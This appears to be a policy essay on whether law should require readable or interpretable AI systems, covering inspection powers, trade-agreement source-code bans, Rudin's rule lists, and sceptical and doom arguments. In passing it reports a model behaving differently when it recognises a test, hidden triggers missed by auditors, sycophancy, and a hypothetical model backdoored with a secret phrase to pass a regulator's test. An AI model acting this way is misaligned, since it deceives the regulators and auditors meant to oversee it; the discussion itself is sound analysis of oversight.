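California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives officials no comparable right to inspect models. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them and tell the state about critical safety incidents. An investigator can compare these documents with one another and with what the company did. That may be enough to expose a broken promise, but inspecting a model's weights for faults would require another legal power, such as a court order.

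Trade agreements limit governments' power to demand source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each country to demand access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using software from the other two. A regulator or court may still require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, has a similar ban, but it applies only to mass-market software and excludes software used in critical infrastructure.

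Under clauses like these, a government could probably demand the training code of one model after an accident, but could not make every foreign developer submit its code before selling a model. Neither agreement mentions weights. A company resisting a general demand for weights would have to argue that they are source code, or an algorithm expressed in it. Under Article 74(13) of the AI Act, the same company would have reason to argue that weights are not source code.

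Governments disagree about whether such bans are wise. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code rule in the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce, to leave room to regulate technology companies domestically. The text negotiators settled on in July 2024 has no such rule, but the bans in existing agreements remain.

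## The arguments over requiring readable source or interpretable designs

A right to inspect a model has limited use if the inspector can't understand what the developer hands over. Some people therefore want the law to keep opaque systems out of high-stakes work. Such a law could require readable source, meaning a program or explanation of the network that people can follow, or an interpretable design, meaning a system built to be readable from the start.

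The argument for either kind of rule has four premises:

1. Developers should show that a high-stakes system is safe before anyone uses it.
2. Tests cover only a sample of the inputs the system may receive.
3. Only knowledge of the system's mechanism covers the rest.
4. People can have that knowledge only if the mechanism is in a form they can read.

Together they imply that nobody should rely on an unreadable system when the stakes are high.

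### Showing that a system is safe

*Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to provide evidence that a model is safe. It criticises the approach of counting a model as safe if evaluators look for evidence of danger and find none. The *AuditBench* experiments support this, since even with the best tool the auditing agent often missed the hidden behaviour. *Declare and Justify* (2024) adds that developers don't build in a model's capabilities one by one, so they can't be sure what it will be able to do before they test it, and sometimes they can't be sure afterwards either.

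A very strict version of this premise would do harm. Suppose a network that sorts hospital patients misses 2% of emergencies, while the nurses who now do the job miss 4%. If the hospital waits for proof that the network is safe, it will miss 200 more emergencies in every 10,000.

A regulator can avoid this by asking the developer to show only that the network misses fewer emergencies than the nurses do, but an ordinary trial can show that without anyone reading the network. The argument for readability is stronger when the standard allows no failures, as with a model that must never help anyone make a biological weapon.

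### What clean tests say about other inputs

Tests cover only a sample of inputs, but testers can learn a lot from that sample about the rest. If a tester draws n inputs at random from those the system will receive in use and finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure suggest that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, which is good enough for many products.

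This calculation doesn't help if an attacker chooses the inputs, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. It also requires a huge number of tests when failures have to be very rare. It takes 3 million tests without a failure to show that a chatbot fails no more than once in a million messages, and at that rate a chatbot that answers a billion messages a day would still fail 1,000 times a day.

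*Declare and Justify* argues that regulation needs developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. One such assumption might be that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. An auditor with access to the activations can check this, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. The check is a reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't require the whole model to be readable.

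### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

An auditor can sometimes cover every input by understanding only a small part of a system. Suppose a network recommends insulin doses, and the pump's code ends with this line:

dose = min(network_output, 5)

The pump can't deliver more than 5 units at a time, whatever the network recommends. It could still deliver too little, so the auditor would want a second safeguard against that. For a chatbot, nobody can write a similar line of code that blocks all harmful advice. The third premise is therefore most convincing for systems whose harms are hard to prevent with simple code.

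Current explanations of mechanisms have the same weakness as tests, because researchers usually derive them from a sample of inputs. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that researchers may find one computation behind a behaviour and miss others, and that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. ARC's analysis of its ten-weight network covers every input, as the premise requires, but nobody has a comparable analysis of a commercial model.

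Commenters on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post by Neel Nanda, debated how much of a model researchers would need to understand. One suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, much as a developer could run an extracted program in place of a network. Another replied that the "understood" part might still carry hidden information, for instance in the exact values of its activations, and that many individually sensible rules might combine in unexpected ways. A third pointed out that existing explanations account for about 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they address.

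I think the suggestion is right in principle, but for now the remaining model would be far too weak to use.

An auditor who understands a model's mechanism also has to persuade other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on its behaviour. Suppose an auditor finds what looks like a plan to deceive in a model's activations, but the model has never deceived anyone. The developer can reply that the auditor's tool is wrong. That reply is much weaker if the same reading reliably predicts when the model will lie. So even a regulator with excellent interpretability tools would need behavioural tests.

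### Whether people have to be able to read it

A computer can check a proof that no person could follow, so a system might be proven safe even if nobody can read it. People would need to read only the specification and the program that checks the proof. This is a good objection to requiring readable designs when someone can write the specification, as with the aircraft collision networks. It doesn't work for a property such as deception, which nobody has turned into a formula. A person then has to judge what the system is doing, and needs a description they can understand.

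A description of a network that people can understand may not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for ideas that a network relies on and that people can't learn even with good explanations and a lot of effort. They conjecture that people can understand networks' algorithms, which implies that few or no alien concepts matter, but they say they offer no argument for this conjecture. If alien concepts are common in the most capable networks, a rule requiring readability would in effect ban those networks.

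*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* objects to pessimism based on worst cases. Cryptography makes it impossible to prove certain things about programs in general, but engineers can still verify important real programs, including versions of the Linux kernel. However, people wrote those programs and could organise them to make verification easier, so the example supports designing systems to be readable more than it supports reading trained networks afterwards.

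### Three rules against 130 factors

For some high-stakes decisions, a readable system may be as accurate as an opaque one. The best-known argument for this is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which argues against using an opaque model and adding an explanation later.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. It takes more than 130 factors into account, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on people in Broward County, Florida:

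1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the Broward County data. Anyone can audit the list completely in a few minutes. It classifies an 18-year-old man with no record as a likely offender and an 18-year-old woman with three prior offences as an unlikely one. A judge who finds that unacceptable can see it immediately and object.

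CORELS finds such a list by making this quantity as small as possible:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute and guaranteed that no other list would score better.

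Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of COMPAS surveys will contain an error. If each survey had exactly 130 entries and errors were independent, 73% of surveys would contain one, compared with about 3% for the three entries that the rule list needs.

Rudin argues that any explanation of an opaque model produced afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the COMPAS scores, using race as one of the inputs, and then accused COMPAS of racial bias. COMPAS itself may not use race except through correlated facts such as age and criminal history. An explanation can therefore predict a system's outputs well and still be wrong about how the system works.

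COMPAS is a slightly odd example for a debate about neural networks, because experts designed it by hand. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. In that case, a rule requiring disclosure would be enough, and the company wouldn't have to redesign the model.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to language

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data, such as a table with columns for age and number of arrests. Each column already means something, so a short rule can use it directly. By contrast, a single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Much of what a neural network does is build useful features from these pixels or words. A rule list for photographs would need someone to supply those features first.

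Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but argues that designers can still make models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. The evidence since then is mixed. Steerling-8B performs nearly as well as similar open models, but most of its computation is still opaque. For language, nobody has yet produced a model that is as readable as the Florida rule list and performs as well as a trained network.

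The Florida comparison is limited evidence even for tabular data. It covers one county, and two tools can be equally accurate without either being good. Rudin, who has worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, reports never having found a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. This testimony is useful, but Rudin is unusually skilled at building interpretable models and admits that many organisations have no one who can.

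Readability can also improve accuracy by exposing faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms gave results within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from understanding the models, correcting the data and trying again. Rudin also cites a network that read X-rays and had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which described the equipment and not the patient. Testing it on more X-rays from the same hospitals might never have revealed this.

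### The argument that there is nothing short to read

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in their AI Frontiers essay, doubt that large networks have a readable form. They compare these networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They also point out that people can't fully explain their own choices. A driver who picks one parking space over the next often can't say why, and a network of similar complexity may have no neat reason for its outputs either.

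Their most important argument is that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so its behaviour probably can't be reduced to an explanation of about a paragraph. If it could, developers could probably make the model far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could spot a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved the problem ages ago. GPT-6 Astra's poor handwritten digit recognisers are consistent with this.

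A paragraph is too strict a limit, however, because engineers work with programs that are millions of lines long. If researchers could compress two terabytes of weights by a factor of a million, a team of auditors could read the result, which would be about two megabytes of text, or a few long books.

Hendrycks and Hiscott answer this objection better than they answer most others. They argue that compression keeps the general patterns but loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A summary could therefore omit the one rare trigger the auditor needed to know about.

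They also argue that more than a decade of effort in the field has produced almost no returns. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network supposedly relies on, barely changed in one 2020 test when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model responsible for one task, but its explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

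### Replies to Hendrycks and Hiscott

Potts (2025) doesn't name them but answers several of the same arguments in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* stresses that researchers can observe and alter any part of a network as often as they like. Goodfire also guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so the field had barely started. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in this view, but its point about the size of the field is fair. Its point about access is weaker, since ARC also had complete access to its 432-weight network.

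Potts concedes that interpretability had no safety successes as of August 2025. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that caused it. Potts adds that anyone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should invest mainly in adversarial testing for now, and in interpretability for the longer term.

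Since then, Anthropic's experiments with Sonnet 4.5 have exposed a misleading test result, and its study of Opus 4.6 has led researchers to faulty training data. It is no longer reasonable to say that the returns are close to zero. But both investigations studied patterns across many neurons, which is roughly the "representation engineering" that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and neither produced anything like readable source code.

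The two approaches may also be less distinct than the essay suggests. One reader replied with results from a small language model fine-tuned on the writings of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 features added by fine-tuning, 13 had almost no effect when removed one at a time. When the reader grouped features that were active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. This is one informal report, but it shows how a search that starts with small parts can lead to larger patterns.

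None of this justifies a rule requiring complete explanations now. Even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are wrong about what will be possible in ten years, they could still be right that a law shouldn't depend on such explanations today.

### People, medicines and ordinary software

Society relies on many things that nobody fully understands. A hospital hires a surgeon on the basis of exams and past operations, without inspecting the surgeon's brain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, long before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. If a good record is enough for surgeons and medicines, it is fair to ask why a network should have to meet a higher standard.

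One answer is that copies of a network fail together. If one surgeon has a dangerous habit, surgeons at other hospitals probably don't share it, but a model with a hidden trigger has that trigger in every hospital that uses it. People also have long experience of other people, so they can guess fairly well how a surgeon will act in a situation no exam covered. They have much less experience of language models, and each new model may differ from the last.

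The main difference between testing a drug and testing a neural network is that a drug can't recognise a clinical trial and act more safely until it ends. Attackers also don't search for the one patient in a million whom a drug will harm. Even so, a trial can miss rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's Eric Ho argues that scientists can learn much more by studying how a drug works in the body than from a trial alone. He is right, but that is a reason to do both, not to withhold a drug until its mechanism is known. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin before 1971, when researchers discovered how it works.

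Another problem with the proposed rule is that a long program may be readable, pass inspection and still be unsafe. Anyone could read the code of Bash, a program that runs commands on many computers, but a serious security flaw called Shellshock stayed in it from 1989 to 2014. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, whose code was also public, lasted two years.

Readable source makes a fault much easier to repair. Once someone had found the Shellshock bug, programmers could see which lines caused it and change them. Someone who finds a harmful behaviour in a network usually has to train the network further and hope the behaviour has gone. Several methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it.

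Volkswagen's diesel cars are a warning for both sides. For years, their software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. People wrote the code, and an inspector with access to it could in principle have found the trick. Researchers instead exposed it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, which shows that better tests can sometimes reveal what a readable design is meant to reveal.

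### Meeting the rule in form only

A developer could satisfy a badly written rule without making the network any easier to understand. If the rule required only "source code", the developer could submit a few hundred lines of Python with a trillion weights listed as constants, and if it required named concepts, the developer could choose names that hide part of what the network uses those concepts for.

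A poor explanation can also easily satisfy a duty to explain. Rudin criticizes the European Union's data protection law for this, because it did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan, while revealing almost nothing about how the model treats other applicants.

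A developer could game even a harder test, such as one in which the regulator asks developers to predict their model's outputs on new prompts without running the model. The developer could train the model to give simple, predictable answers unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, and share that phrase with customers but not with the regulator. As with the diesel cars, the developer would pass because the model behaved differently during the test than in normal use.

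Publishing a system's rules can also help people get around them. Rudin replies that a well-designed score shouldn't have this problem, since whatever raises a credit score ought to make someone a better borrower. This holds for credit but not for fraud detection, where a criminal who knows the rules can evade detection and keep committing fraud. For such systems, showing the rules to an auditor in confidence is better than publishing them.

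Another worry is that careful developers would obey the rule and lose the market to those who ignore it. Weight-sparse models need at least 100 times the computation of ordinary ones, so a company that had to use them couldn't compete. A country can partly avoid this problem by regulating use instead of development. For example, if its courts may use only readable risk scores, foreign and domestic suppliers have to meet the same standard. Regulating use doesn't help with harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks by an opaque model running abroad.

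### The case for not building opaque systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much stronger rule for the most powerful systems. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", and that nobody should build a superintelligence this way. Their prediction of disaster, as quoted in Lawfare, applies to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, not to every small network that nobody can read.

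*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could say exactly what every number in it meant, because they wouldn't have put a number there otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to what the big problems in AI require. They don't derive these figures, and the wide range is a reason not to take either end too seriously.

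Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked a small Llama model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. Some of the most active parts of the network were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 when the numbers are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

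Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think that reading a model would be enough. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, they consider developers who ask an AI for plans to make later AIs safe. The developers can keep asking for new plans until they get one in which they see no flaws, but that plan may just be too complicated for them to judge. A rule requiring readable models would help people notice such problems, but not work out how to build a system without them.

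Their position doesn't have to mean a permanent ban. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that intelligence is a natural phenomenon that science can eventually understand, and that this bears on whether people could someday build a superintelligence safely.

### Replies to Yudkowsky and Soares

Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on parables and analogies and offering no theory that data could refute. This criticism is reasonable when applied to the book's confidence that everyone would die, but less fair to its claim about opacity. People can test that claim by trying to explain a network, as ARC challenged others to do with its network of 432 weights.

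Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accepts that language models are grown, but says that they only predict text and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals, plan and act use traditional, interpretable methods. This describes current agents poorly. People write the code that runs an agent's tools and stores its notes, but the network's output usually determines what the agent tries next. In the security tests that went wrong at Anthropic, reading the surrounding code would have shown what Claude could reach, but not what it would do there.

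Neither reply mentions a weakness in the Deep Blue comparison. Deep Blue's engineers knew what every number in it meant, but they couldn't predict all of its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. They could still trust it, largely because all it could do was choose a chess move. A system with a much wider job would need more than well-understood numbers to be safe.

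If a powerful system is opaque, nobody can rule out by inspection that it would be disastrous, but its opacity alone doesn't show that it would be. Whether this uncertainty is a good enough reason not to build the system depends on who has the burden of proof and how bad the worst outcome would be. Someone who finds the book's prediction far too confident could still support a halt because inspection can't rule out disaster. It is also possible to accept the whole argument about opacity and think that the benefits, or the danger of leaving the technology to less careful developers, justify going ahead.

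### Demands that stop short of full readability

A regulator doesn't have to choose between requiring full readability and requiring nothing. The table compares three more limited demands.

| Demand | Where it could work now | What the inspector gets | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable designs for certain uses | Scores calculated from a few meaningful facts | The complete decision rule | The readable system is less accurate, or its names are misleading |
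| White-box access for auditors | Any trained network | The means to search for faults | The auditor finds nothing although a fault exists |
| A stated level of explained behaviour | Small networks with a clear task | A score for the explanation | A high average score hides a rare failure |

Rudin proposes two versions of the first demand. The stronger version would forbid using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither would stop a hospital from using an opaque network that clearly saves more lives than an interpretable model would.

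The law already requires some assessments to be explainable, as Amodei notes, so the principle isn't new. Regulators would still have to decide what "equally well" means. If an opaque model misses 100 tumours in 10,000 scans and a readable one misses 105, choosing the readable one means missing five more tumours. The weaker version leaves that choice to the people responsible, but makes them report the difference in accuracy. I think it is the easiest of these demands to justify, because it adds little work and would expose cases like COMPAS, where opacity seems to bring no benefit.

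For large language models there is no readable alternative of equal quality, so Rudin's stronger rule would have no effect. Requiring white-box access would be more useful for these models. European officials already have some powers to require it, and developers can comply without changing their models. The benefit in *AuditBench* was modest, but access becomes more valuable as auditors' tools improve. A rule should also guarantee auditors enough time to finish their work.

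A rule requiring a stated level of explained behaviour is less exact than it sounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a maxim that nobody can interpret a network in general, only at a given scale of precision, and they add that how to measure precision depends on the interpreter's aims. A company could meet almost any threshold by choosing a generous measure, such as one that counts a sparse model's zero weights as explained.

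The rule would also have to specify what the explanation must cover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people interact with whole systems, which may combine a network with tools, memory and other models. A developer could explain 95% of a network's predictions but very little of what an agent does with them over several hours.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues suggest judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. A regulator could apply this idea by asking for specific results instead of a percentage. For instance, it could require a developer to use its explanation to predict a failure nobody had seen, then let an outsider check the prediction. OpenAI's researchers used their account of a circuit that counts brackets to correctly predict mistakes on long lists. Passing such a test would show that the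 developer understood one behaviour well, and the regulator would have to decide which others to ask about.
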